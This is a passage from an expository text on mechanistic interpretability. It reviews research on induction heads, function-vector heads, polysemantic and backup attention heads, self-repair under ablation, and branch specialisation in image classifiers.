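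Elhage and colleagues examined one two-layer model closely, and all its induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both tables. The positive signs are evidence for the mechanism even if the researchers picked out these heads because their keys drew heavily on the previous-token head, since that connection could just as well have had negative eigenvalues. The heads also attended to the right positions in a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, which is very different from the text they were trained on.

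The original analysis made the model look slightly simpler than it is, because a software bug had hidden some connections between heads. The corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The minimal two-head circuit therefore leaves out part of what these induction heads match on.

### A sudden change early in training

Language models predict tokens late in a text better than tokens near its start, because they have more context. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call this in-context learning and propose that induction heads are responsible for most of it. They measure it by subtracting the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th. They define an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's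 earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's score.

The team followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The loss was lower on the 500th token than on the 50th, and this gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. With a gap of 0.4, the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss showed a small bump. Ordinary one-layer models showed none of these changes.

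The models also began to make the mistakes that an induction head would cause. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, they became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Heads and ability could appear together because of some common cause, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make induction easier. In their "smeared key" models, each head replaces the key at position $j$ with a mixture

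$$k'_j=s\,k_j+(1-s)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $s$ is a trainable number between 0 and 1. The key now contains information about the preceding token, so the model no longer needs a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. This is a different kind of evidence from removing a head after training. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, such an ablation shows only that the finished model needs the head, not that the ability developed because the head formed.

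Olsson and colleagues also ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models that also had layers of neurons, removing induction heads reduced in-context learning too, but neurons and heads may interact in ways that make the heads' share hard to measure. For the largest models they had no ablations, and they graded their own evidence accordingly:

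| Claim about in-context learning | Small attention-only models | Small models with neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The "medium" rating for the second claim seems generous for large models. The team had only about 15 snapshots of each one, so the heads and the ability could have appeared at somewhat different times without anyone noticing. Models may also learn to combine heads across layers in general during this period, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. The steady score after the change doesn't rule out later mechanisms either, because the models keep getting better at the 50th token, which makes it harder to stay 0.4 ahead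 of it.

A few heads remain unexplained. In a six-layer model with neurons, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on in-context learning from removing the others. Some models with more than 16 layers have heads that attend to the token an induction head would, but lower that token's score.

An induction head could follow the rule used to describe it exactly and still account for little of a large model's ability.

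### Three parts that have to work together

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues investigated why the heads appear so suddenly. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a task that requires induction. Each sequence contains two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The network has to give that character's label. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising them doesn't help. For a long time the network guessed between the two labels in the sequence and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

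Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. From the start of training, they fixed some of the network's activations at the values they would have if that part of the computation already worked. Then they watched how quickly the network learned the rest. They identified three parts:

- attending to the previous token and copying it into the record
- matching the query to the right record
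- copying the label to the output

With the other two clamped, copying improved smoothly from the start, and so, more or less, did matching. The sudden change comes from learning the parts together, because each is of little use until the others work. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that learns a product of three vectors, and the effect is easy to see with three numbers. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ each start at 0.01, and training minimises $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at the rate

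$$\frac{da}{dt}=bc\,(1-abc),$$

which is tiny while $b$ and $c$ are small.

| Numbers the model has to learn | Time until each reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 98 |
| $a$ and $b$, with $c$ fixed at 1 | 4.1 |
| $a$ alone, with $b$ and $c$ fixed at 1 | 0.7 |

Singh and colleagues also used clamping to find out why some data delay the formation of induction heads. Using more kinds of character slowed only the learning of matching, and using more labels slowed only the learning of copying. They suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models for the same reason.

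### Why several heads learn the same rule

The second layer in these networks had eight heads, and all eight learned to behave like induction heads to some degree. The strongest could solve the task almost alone, with 98% accuracy, and the other seven together also reached about 98% without it. Removing any one of those seven had almost no effect, as one would expect if they did the same job. Singh and colleagues therefore also switched off all the second-layer heads except one, to see what that head could do by itself.

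The network didn't need eight induction heads. When the team trained it with only one second-layer head active, it learned the task whichever head they chose, though later than the full network did. Training apparently pushes all the heads towards the same useful operation, and some learn it sooner because of their random initial weights. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first and strongest in the full network, but the order of the rest differed, so the heads probably influence one another as they learn.

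The previous-token heads were redundant too. The first layer had three, with no fixed pairing between them and the induction heads. A complete circuit diagram would therefore be much messier than the two-head version, even though each head follows a simple rule.

### Nineteen directions, of which three matter

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives mathematically how an induction head forms. The paper's network has two layers with one head each, and its input is a list of $N$ pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items again. All items and labels are random vectors of dimension $D$. The network has $28D^2$ weights, or 280,000 if $D=100$. If all the weights start at zero, training can move them in only 19 directions, whatever the size of the network.

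The proof relies on the symmetry of the data. Rotating all the item vectors together gives an equally likely dataset, so the average gradient can't be biased towards any direction among the items. A matrix that stays the same under every such rotation must be a multiple of the identity matrix, which has only one adjustable number. The same argument applies to the labels and, with a small change, to the positions. Each block of the weight matrices therefore has at most two adjustable numbers, and there are 19 in total.

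Only three of the 19 numbers grew large in training:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label whose record matches it.
- $\gamma$ sends the retrieved label to the output.

Together they form an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three numbers and held the other 16 at zero, the head emerged slightly faster.

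The numbers grow in the reverse of the order in which the network uses them. An untrained head attends equally to everything, so it outputs the average of all the items and labels. The correct label's share of this average is small, roughly proportional to $1/N$, but it is enough for $\gamma$ to start growing. Once $\gamma$ has grown, matching becomes useful, but the records are still weak, so $\beta$ receives a signal of order $1/N^2$. After $\beta$ grows, $\alpha$ grows quickly. The total time is proportional to $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs makes the head take about four times as long to form. Proving this order and timing requires further assumptions, including perpendicular inputs and a final item that always comes from the last pair.

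The network has only one head per layer, so the proof doesn't explain why several induction heads form. Adding a second head to a layer and initialising both at zero would not help, because permutation symmetry would keep them identical throughout training.

### Which properties make the description work

Several properties of induction heads could explain why one sentence describes them so well. Units from the earlier sections share some of these properties, so comparing them with induction heads helps to identify which properties are important.

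| Property | Induction head | Neuron in a modular-addition network | Typical neuron in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line rule | Yes | For its activation, but not for its effect on the answer | Usually no |
| Exact test | Repeated random tokens | All possible inputs | No |
| Attention pattern to inspect | Yes | No | No |
| Readable weights | In small attention-only models | Yes | Rarely |
| Recurs across training runs | The rule does, in varying heads | The algorithm does, with varying frequencies | Rarely |
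| Sharp onset | Yes | Yes | Not known |
| Training rewards one operation | Strongly | Yes | Many operations at once |

The most important property is probably that the rule is the same for every token. If relabelling the vocabulary doesn't change a task, all pairs of different tokens are equivalent, so the table of matching scores needs only two values, one for "same token" and one for "different tokens". Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change where a head attends, so only the difference between the two values matters. The table's 2.5 billion entries then reduce to a single number, and "attend where the tokens match" describes the table completely.

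In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result of this kind for transformers with many heads and layers, and for a class of tasks that require finding and reusing patterns in the context. If the weights start in a certain small set with easily interpreted coordinates, training keeps them there. Experiments suggest that networks that start elsewhere move towards this set, but there is no proof of this. Where several circuits could solve the task, the random initial weights determine which one the network learns, and a small change in those weights can lead it to learn a different one.

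Real text has only part of this symmetry. "Obama" often follows "Barack" whether or not the name has appeared before, and relabelling the vocabulary would destroy that pattern. Most neurons respond to patterns like this. A neuron that is active in medical texts depends on which words are medical, so an exact description would have to list those words or rely on a human category that may not quite fit. The modular-addition networks are an intermediate case, because only some relabellings of the numbers leave their task unchanged. A description of one still has to list its frequencies.

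Readable weights do not give a clean description of a head unless it follows a simple rule, as induction heads do. Elhage and colleagues could read every weight in their one-layer models, whose heads mostly store statements like "if 'keep' came earlier and the current token is 'in', predict 'mind'". A head that stores this and also "keep … at bay" has to promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" as well, because it computes where to attend separately from what to predict. Such heads are fully transparent, but the only accurate description of one is an enormous table. Elhage and colleagues compare this kind of understanding to knowing what it means to query a large database.

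Researchers can also describe what an induction head does without being able to read its weights. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour in models whose weights they could not interpret. They also saw signs that GPT-2 uses a different mechanism, in which a head in an earlier layer finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the next position. The same description of behaviour fits both kinds of induction head, though their circuits differ.

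Repeated random tokens are a good test because they remove every other reason to predict the right token. A neuron described as responding to French legal text has no comparable test, since any French legal text also contains particular words, grammar and punctuation. But the random-token test can't show that a description is complete. In their 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that pass it and also do more abstract things:

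| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies repeated text | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Helps to translate between English, French and German | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matches examples of the same category | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head attends to the word in an earlier-language version of the text that corresponds to the next word of the translation. The category head, given labelled phrases such as "April frog" and "purple frog", puts about 65% of its attention on earlier phrases of the right type. The description "finds an earlier occurrence of the current token" would not predict either behaviour. A broader description, such as "finds something similar and continues by analogy", would cover both, but it is less exact and therefore harder to test, because someone has to decide what counts as similar.

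Attention patterns made the heads easier to discover. A pattern shows which tokens a head takes information from, while a neuron's activation is a single number that doesn't show where its input came from. Elhage and colleagues made much faster progress with heads than with neurons, for which they found it hard even to form hypotheses. But all heads have attention patterns, including heads that nobody can describe. The patterns can also mislead. The previous-token head's pattern doesn't show that another head will use its output for matching, and in one of the modular-addition networks two heads had striking patterns that almost cancelled out.

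A description is more useful when it fits many models, because researchers can apply it to models they have not yet studied. This is truer of the induction rule than of particular heads. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined three language models with about a billion parameters and found that induction appeared early in all of them, but the heads responsible changed during training. In one model, OLMoE, the two heads that were initially most selective for induction had scores of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. An early label for either head would have been wrong later, even though the model still performed induction.

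The sharp onset helped researchers notice induction heads and connect them to in-context learning, but it is unlikely to be why the heads can be described cleanly. Networks that grok modular addition also improve suddenly, but their neurons are harder to describe. How sharp the onset looks also depends on the measure. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that in a two-layer language model, the connection between previous-token heads and induction heads strengthened gradually from about step 2,000, while most of the change in prefix matching came after step 8,500.

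How often the operation is useful in the training data probably matters more. Names and phrases recur in almost every kind of text, so one rule improves predictions on many tokens, enough to produce a visible bump in the overall loss. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training, not concentrated around the time the heads first formed. The heads kept developing even when the researchers hid 95% of the samples during the critical period. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the most important features got their own neurons while less important ones shared, and something similar may happen with heads. Most of the features that neurons respond to are useful on far fewer tokens, so putting several of them on the same neuron harms the model's predictions less.

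## Attention heads in larger models that overlap or do several jobs

A one-sentence description fits induction heads well in small models. Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads also account for most in-context learning in large models, where the evidence was weaker. Function-vector heads, which Todd and colleagues described in 2024, are another candidate explanation. At the end of a prompt such as "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", the output of a function-vector head contains information about the task, which here is to give the opposite. Researchers can average this output over many antonym prompts, combine it with the averages from similar heads, and add the result to the model's activations on a prompt without examples. The model then tends to produce an antonym.

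### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head an induction score, based on its attention in sequences of repeated random tokens, and a function-vector score. For the second score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's ten examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

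In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the rest, the overlap was 5% to 15%. The lack of overlap means little for the smallest models, because 2% of their 48 heads is a single head. The two scores are also correlated, and in most models the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

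Because of this correlation, removing the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations, this time sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

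Yin and Steinhardt got a different result when they used Olsson and colleagues' measure, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Induction heads then mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though less clearly as models grew. Oddly, Olsson and colleagues saw this measure improve when they removed most other heads, apparently because damage to ordinary prediction left more for the context to contribute. So the description of what induction heads do still holds, but they are probably not what lets a large model learn a task from a few examples.

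Some heads changed roles during training. In the Pythia models, a family with published training checkpoints, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which later fell. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector heads become induction heads, and suggest that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They think it less likely that these heads do both jobs, because function-vector heads without notable induction scores matter so much for accuracy.

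### Heads that work against the right answer

"Function-vector head" covers heads with opposite effects. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models examples of number pairs labelled A or B by a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is greater than 7". Among the heads that responded to the labels, some supported the correct answer, and Wang calls these writers. Others, the cancellers, lowered its probability relative to the wrong answer. For one rule family in the 410-million-parameter model, removing each group had these effects:

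| Heads removed | Change in the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one |
|---|---|
| Writers | −0.25 |
| Cancellers | +0.29 |
| Both | About 0 |

Someone who removed all these heads together might conclude that they have nothing to do with the task. But removing only the cancellers raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4% in one combination of model and rule family, and accuracy also rose in the other five. The model was hardly better than random guessing to begin with, so we may learn little from these cancellers about tasks that a model does well. The labels also don't reliably predict what a head will do in a different task. One group of cancellers from a rule task supported the right answer when the task was to give antonyms.

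A more specific proposal is that function-vector heads perform induction on abstract patterns instead of particular tokens. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this in Gemma 2-2B with patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first, and ABB, where it repeats the second. Adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. If the abstract induction heads produce the function vector, adding it should still work when those heads are removed. Removing them made no difference on ABB but lowered accuracy to 65% on ABA, so the results fit the proposal fully for ABB but only partly for ABA.

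### Separate routes for tokens and meanings

Ordinary induction copies one token at a time, which doesn't explain how a model translates a word when its translation has a different number of tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy whole words. The word "waxwing", for example, might consist of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". They placed such a word after a string of random tokens and then repeated the string, so that "w" should come next. At that point they took the output of one head and inserted it into a prompt where the earlier text was different. If this made "ax" more likely one token later, after "w", the head was probably carrying information about the whole word. They called these concept induction heads, and used a similar test with random tokens to identify token induction heads.

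The two scores were uncorrelated in the four models they studied, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Token heads mostly attend to the next token to be copied, and concept heads to the last token of the next word. To test what each group does, Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with averages. The table shows the pattern in Llama-2-7b:

| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
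|---|---|---|
| Copy a list of random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Give translations, synonyms or antonyms | Largely unaffected | Gets worse |
| Copy a list of English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The last row is consistent with either route alone being enough to copy English words. Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have copied exactly. Without its token heads, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

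Concept heads and function-vector heads also affect translation differently. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about the word "child" and inserted them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt about another word. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the output language but not the word being translated.

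The labels "token head" and "concept head" describe groups of dozens of heads more accurately than individual heads. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest function-vector score. One of Llama-2-7b's strongest token heads also attends to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may simply copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a concept. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads gave less clear results.

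### One head with three jobs

Many heads do several seemingly unrelated things. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) qualitatively studied all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and estimates that at least 90% are polysemantic in this way. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Janiak and colleagues found that one head in a four-layer transformer changed function depending on the context. Removing such a head disrupts several functions at once, so the damage doesn't reveal what any one of them is.

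Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, give an unusually clear example from Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models. Earlier work had identified a head that helps to compute the length of the current line of text. When Luger and colleagues looked at its attention across a broad sample of text, they found three behaviours:

| Behaviour | Example | Attends from | Attends to |
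|---|---|---|---|
| Line width | Text with line breaks | A line break | An earlier line break |
| Years | 1776, split into "1" and "776" | "776" | "1" |
| Long words | "interpretability", split in two | "ability" | "interpret" |

The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, which suggests that it processes them differently. This includes the last two, which could be seen as a single job because in both the head links a later piece of something to an earlier piece. Luger and colleagues regard such clusters as only a hint. A stronger test would be to construct three heads, one for each behaviour, and show that together they reproduce the original head.

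Even the description of one behaviour was slightly wrong. The model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and the examples suggested that the head handled all of them. When the researchers tested each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

A head can combine jobs more easily than a neuron can, because it can write in many directions and later layers can use its output alone to distinguish its jobs. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so later layers need information from other neurons to determine which of its triggers was present.

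Other heads may have a single job that is hard to put into words. Luger and colleagues studied a head known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions and found that it also picks out sentiment labels and the next speaker in a dialogue. Their best guess is that it copies whatever the model has marked as relevant, but they consider this description too vague to check against new examples.

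A third head shows that a description can pass a controlled test and still be of little use on ordinary text. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to a country, although one of the cities is elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. But many examples from ordinary text didn't clearly fit this pattern. In a text about Zambia, the head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of "a", so the mismatch between countries was in the activations but not in the visible words. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

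### A head that lowers the score of repeated words

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) sets out to describe one head in GPT-2 Small comprehensively. This head lowers the score of a token that the model is about to predict if the token has already appeared in the text. Suppose a story has mentioned a cat several times, and the earlier layers give "cat" a high score as the next word. The head attends to an earlier "cat" and lowers that score. This makes the prediction worse if the next word really is "cat", but it helps on average because, as Wang summarises the finding, earlier parts of the model predict such tokens too strongly.

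Copy suppression, like induction, follows the same rule for every token, which probably makes it easier to describe. But it depends on what earlier layers predict, so the text alone doesn't show when the head will act.

The copy-suppression head also complicates ablation. If a researcher removes an earlier head that promotes "cat", the copy-suppression head suppresses "cat" less. The score of "cat" therefore falls by less than the earlier head contributed, which makes the earlier head look less important than it was.

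### Heads that the model can do without

Researchers knew before large language models that transformers can lose many heads without much harm. In 2019, Michel and colleagues questioned whether sixteen heads are really better than one. Voita and colleagues concluded that specialised heads contribute most to the model's performance and the rest can be pruned. Later work has also struggled to give every head a role. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) switched off heads in a language model and sorted them into English heads, Hindi heads, heads for both languages, and a "miscellaneous" group.

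If removing a head does no harm, the head may be useless, or another head may be able to do its work. The best-studied example of one head replacing another is in GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2023, Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how it does this. Three heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output.

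Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that the correct name scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing all three name mover heads changes this margin by only 0.28, or 11%, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

A small example shows why removing one head at a time can't detect this. Suppose a model adds the outputs of three heads. The main head outputs $p=1$, a backup head reads that output and produces $\max(0,1-p)$, and the third head always outputs zero.

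| Heads removed | Main | Backup | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Main | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup | 1 | – | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Main and third | – | 1 | – | 1 |
| Main and backup | – | – | 0 | 0 |

In the intact model, neither the backup's output nor the effect of removing it distinguishes it from the third head. Gong and colleagues prove a general version of this and propose measuring how much the effect of removing each head grows once the main heads are gone. This avoids testing every pair of heads, but the researcher must already know the main ones. In GPT-2 Small, the method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues started by removing three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell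 to about 40%, so the growth depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much the model is damaged.

### Whether the backups switch on

Researchers call this compensation self-repair, which suggests that other units detect the loss and respond to it. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensating units already counteract the removed unit before the ablation, and do so less once its signal disappears, so nothing switches on. The backup in the table fits part of this account. It follows the same rule before and after the ablation, and produces more only because its input has changed.

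To test their account, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually instead of deleting it. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right answer. Let $\lambda=1$ stand for these neurons' normal activation, $\lambda=-1$ for their activation on the matching statement with the opposite truth value, and $\lambda=0$ for the midpoint. The contribution of a later unit should then follow a straight line,

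$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda .$$

If $\gamma$ is negative, the unit's contribution rises as the signal is withdrawn, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, including neurons and other directions in the weights. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at two values in between fairly well, with $R^2$ from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model, though they acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit too. In GPT-2 Small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

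Earlier work by Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. The new results come mainly from one true-or-false task, and from units selected because their output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth. They are too narrow to settle the question, but if they hold more widely, units become easier to describe, because a backup head would need only one description for its behaviour before and after an ablation.

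The same analysis shows that setting a unit to zero doesn't necessarily remove its signal. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. An activation above the midpoint of 2 signals "true", and one below it signals "false". Setting the activation to zero therefore gives both statements a stronger "false" signal than the false one had originally. Replacing the activation with its average of 2 would remove the signal in both cases, but real pairs of statements have different midpoints, so a single average won't work for every pair.

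### Why duplicates have no unique description

Compensation makes it hard to measure what a head contributes. When heads duplicate each other, there may be no single right answer to find. Take two heads with the same attention pattern $A$, and let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the matrices that determine what each head copies. Together they add to position $i$ the vector

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_1+W_2)\,x_j .$$

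The model's behaviour depends only on the sum of the two matrices, so adding any matrix $M$ to $W_1$ and subtracting it from $W_2$ changes nothing, as long as both results still fit within the limited size of a head. One head might do all the copying while the other does nothing, or each might do half. One might also copy names and promote medical terms while the other suppresses those terms. An accurate description of either head would then mention medicine, even though the pair has no effect on medical terms.

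Two heads in a real model rarely have identical attention patterns, so the freedom to divide work between them is usually only approximate. Describing the pair's combined output avoids the problem, because that output doesn't depend on how the heads share the work.

Ablation can also make a head's role look clearer than it is. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied a head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that seemed involved in adding and subtracting clock times. Removing a set of five heads that included this one damaged performance on this task far more than on others. The head's activations contained readable information about the task, and restoring them at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Many researchers would assign the head a role on this evidence.

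Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If the activation carried the instruction to add, the model should have switched to adding. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, so the activation carried something broader about the prompt. None of the heads in Quirke's tests cleanly transferred an operation, though the tests covered only about half of the planned combinations of model and task. The clock-time head is necessary for the task, but describing it as telling the model to add doesn't predict what its activation does in a new prompt.

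## Branches and modules in vision and recurrent networks

A single head or neuron may be too small to do a whole job, so larger parts of a network could be easier to describe. Some designers build in larger parts such as branches, which are sequences of layers that exchange no information until the network combines their outputs. A branch is one kind of module, a group of units that researchers treat as one part.

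AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has two branches in its first two layers because its designers trained it on two graphics processors. They noticed that the first-layer neurons in one branch mostly detected black-and-white edges and stripes, while those in the other detected gradual changes of colour. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) found similar groupings in a wide range of models.

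Clear examples of specialised branches come from InceptionV1, an image classifier with nine blocks of four branches each. The smallest branch in a block uses 5×5 filters, so each of its neurons takes input from a 5×5 patch of the previous layer's output.

| Layer | Size of the 5×5 branch | Detectors of one kind in the layer | Number in the 5×5 branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 32 of 256 neurons | 9 for black-and-white versus colour | 9 |
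| mixed3b | 96 of 480 neurons | 30 for curves, circles, spirals and similar shapes | 30 |

If the detectors were scattered at random, the probability of the first result would be below $10^{-8}$ and that of the second below $10^{-20}$. These probabilities are less reliable because Voss and colleagues chose the categories after looking at the neurons, but they are so small that chance is still a very poor explanation for the results.

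However, the curve detectors make up less than a third of their branch, which also has disproportionately many detectors for boundaries, eyes and fur. The label "curve branch" is therefore useful for locating the curve detectors, but not for predicting what most neurons in the branch respond to. Other branches are even harder to label. In AlexNet's later layers, Voss and colleagues saw dozens of small clusters of neurons, but found it hard to be confident that these weren't patterns in noise. Specialisation was clearest in branches that made up a small part of their layer.

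### Why limited connections favour grouping

Suppose a second-layer neuron needs to combine three first-layer features. In an ordinary layer, it can take input from all three. In a network with two equal branches, it can take input only from features in its own branch. If features were placed at random, all three would be in the same branch one time in four. Features that later neurons often combine are therefore more useful in the same branch. Voss and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that this creates a feedback loop in which the early part of a branch learns features that its later part can use, and the later part comes to rely on the features available. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) gives a more methodical account of the role of gradient descent, and reports that branched networks for generating images separated pictures of animals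 into recognisable parts such as fur.

Two branches with the same architecture are interchangeable, so the random initial weights must determine which one becomes the colour branch. But according to Voss and colleagues, the division between colour and black-and-white appears consistently when AlexNet is retrained, in other architectures whose first layers have two branches, and in models trained on photographs of places instead of objects.

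A possible reason is that the same division already exists in networks without branches. To test this, Voss and colleagues examined the weights between the first two layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. They applied singular value decomposition, a method that finds the main patterns in a table of numbers, to the absolute values of the weights to see which neurons connect to similar partners. The main pattern separated colour detectors from black-and-white ones. The next appeared to separate fine detail from coarse detail, which suggested that a network with more branches would also divide its features by level of detail. When they trained a network with four branches, two mostly detected black-and-white features and two detected colour, and the branches also differed in level of detail. This is good evidence that the branches follow a structure in the task, although the four-branch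 result comes from one small model.

The results from InceptionV1 are harder to interpret because the 5×5 branches also have larger filters than their neighbours. Voss and colleagues point out that colour features are concentrated in the 5×5 branch of mixed3a and curve features in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, even though the two layers are adjacent and have fairly similar features. Filter size alone can't explain this difference, but it may still matter. Bozoukov (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study five later layers of InceptionV1 and found that similar features tended to be in branches with the same filter size.

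### Modules that fail to divide a known task

Nobody knows the ideal way to divide up the work of classifying photographs. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, therefore used artificial tasks that have one. In the simplest, each example contains two random numbers and a label $c$ that selects a rule, and the correct answer is

$$y=\alpha_c x_1+\beta_c x_2 .$$

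There are $R$ equally common rules and $R$ modules, so each module could learn one rule. The network's output is a weighted sum of the modules' outputs, and the weights show how much each module contributes. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models with 2 to 32 rules. These included models built from attention heads and from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time.

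They measured two different problems. *Collapse* means that some modules go unused. One of their measures of it is $1-R\,p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the average weight of the least-used module. *Poor specialisation* means that knowing which module is active reveals little about the rule. One measure of this is $1-I/\log R$, where $I$ is the mutual information between module and rule. Zero is the best score on both measures. With four rules and four modules, they give:

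| Arrangement | Collapse | Poor specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 0 | 0 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |
| Two modules take one rule each, one takes two rules, and one is unused | 1 | 0.25 |

The last arrangement shows why both measures are needed. The modules divide the rules cleanly, but one module handles two unrelated rules and can only be described by listing both, even though another module is unused.

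Mittal and colleagues compared the trained modular networks with a single large network and with a modular network in which they assigned one module to each rule by hand. The hand-assigned network did best in most comparisons, especially with many rules. Networks that had to learn the assignment did only slightly better than the single large network, and both collapse and poor specialisation worsened as the number of rules grew. Part of the problem was that the modules' weights could depend on the numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ as well as on the rule. But when they let the weights depend only on the rule label, specialisation improved only marginally.

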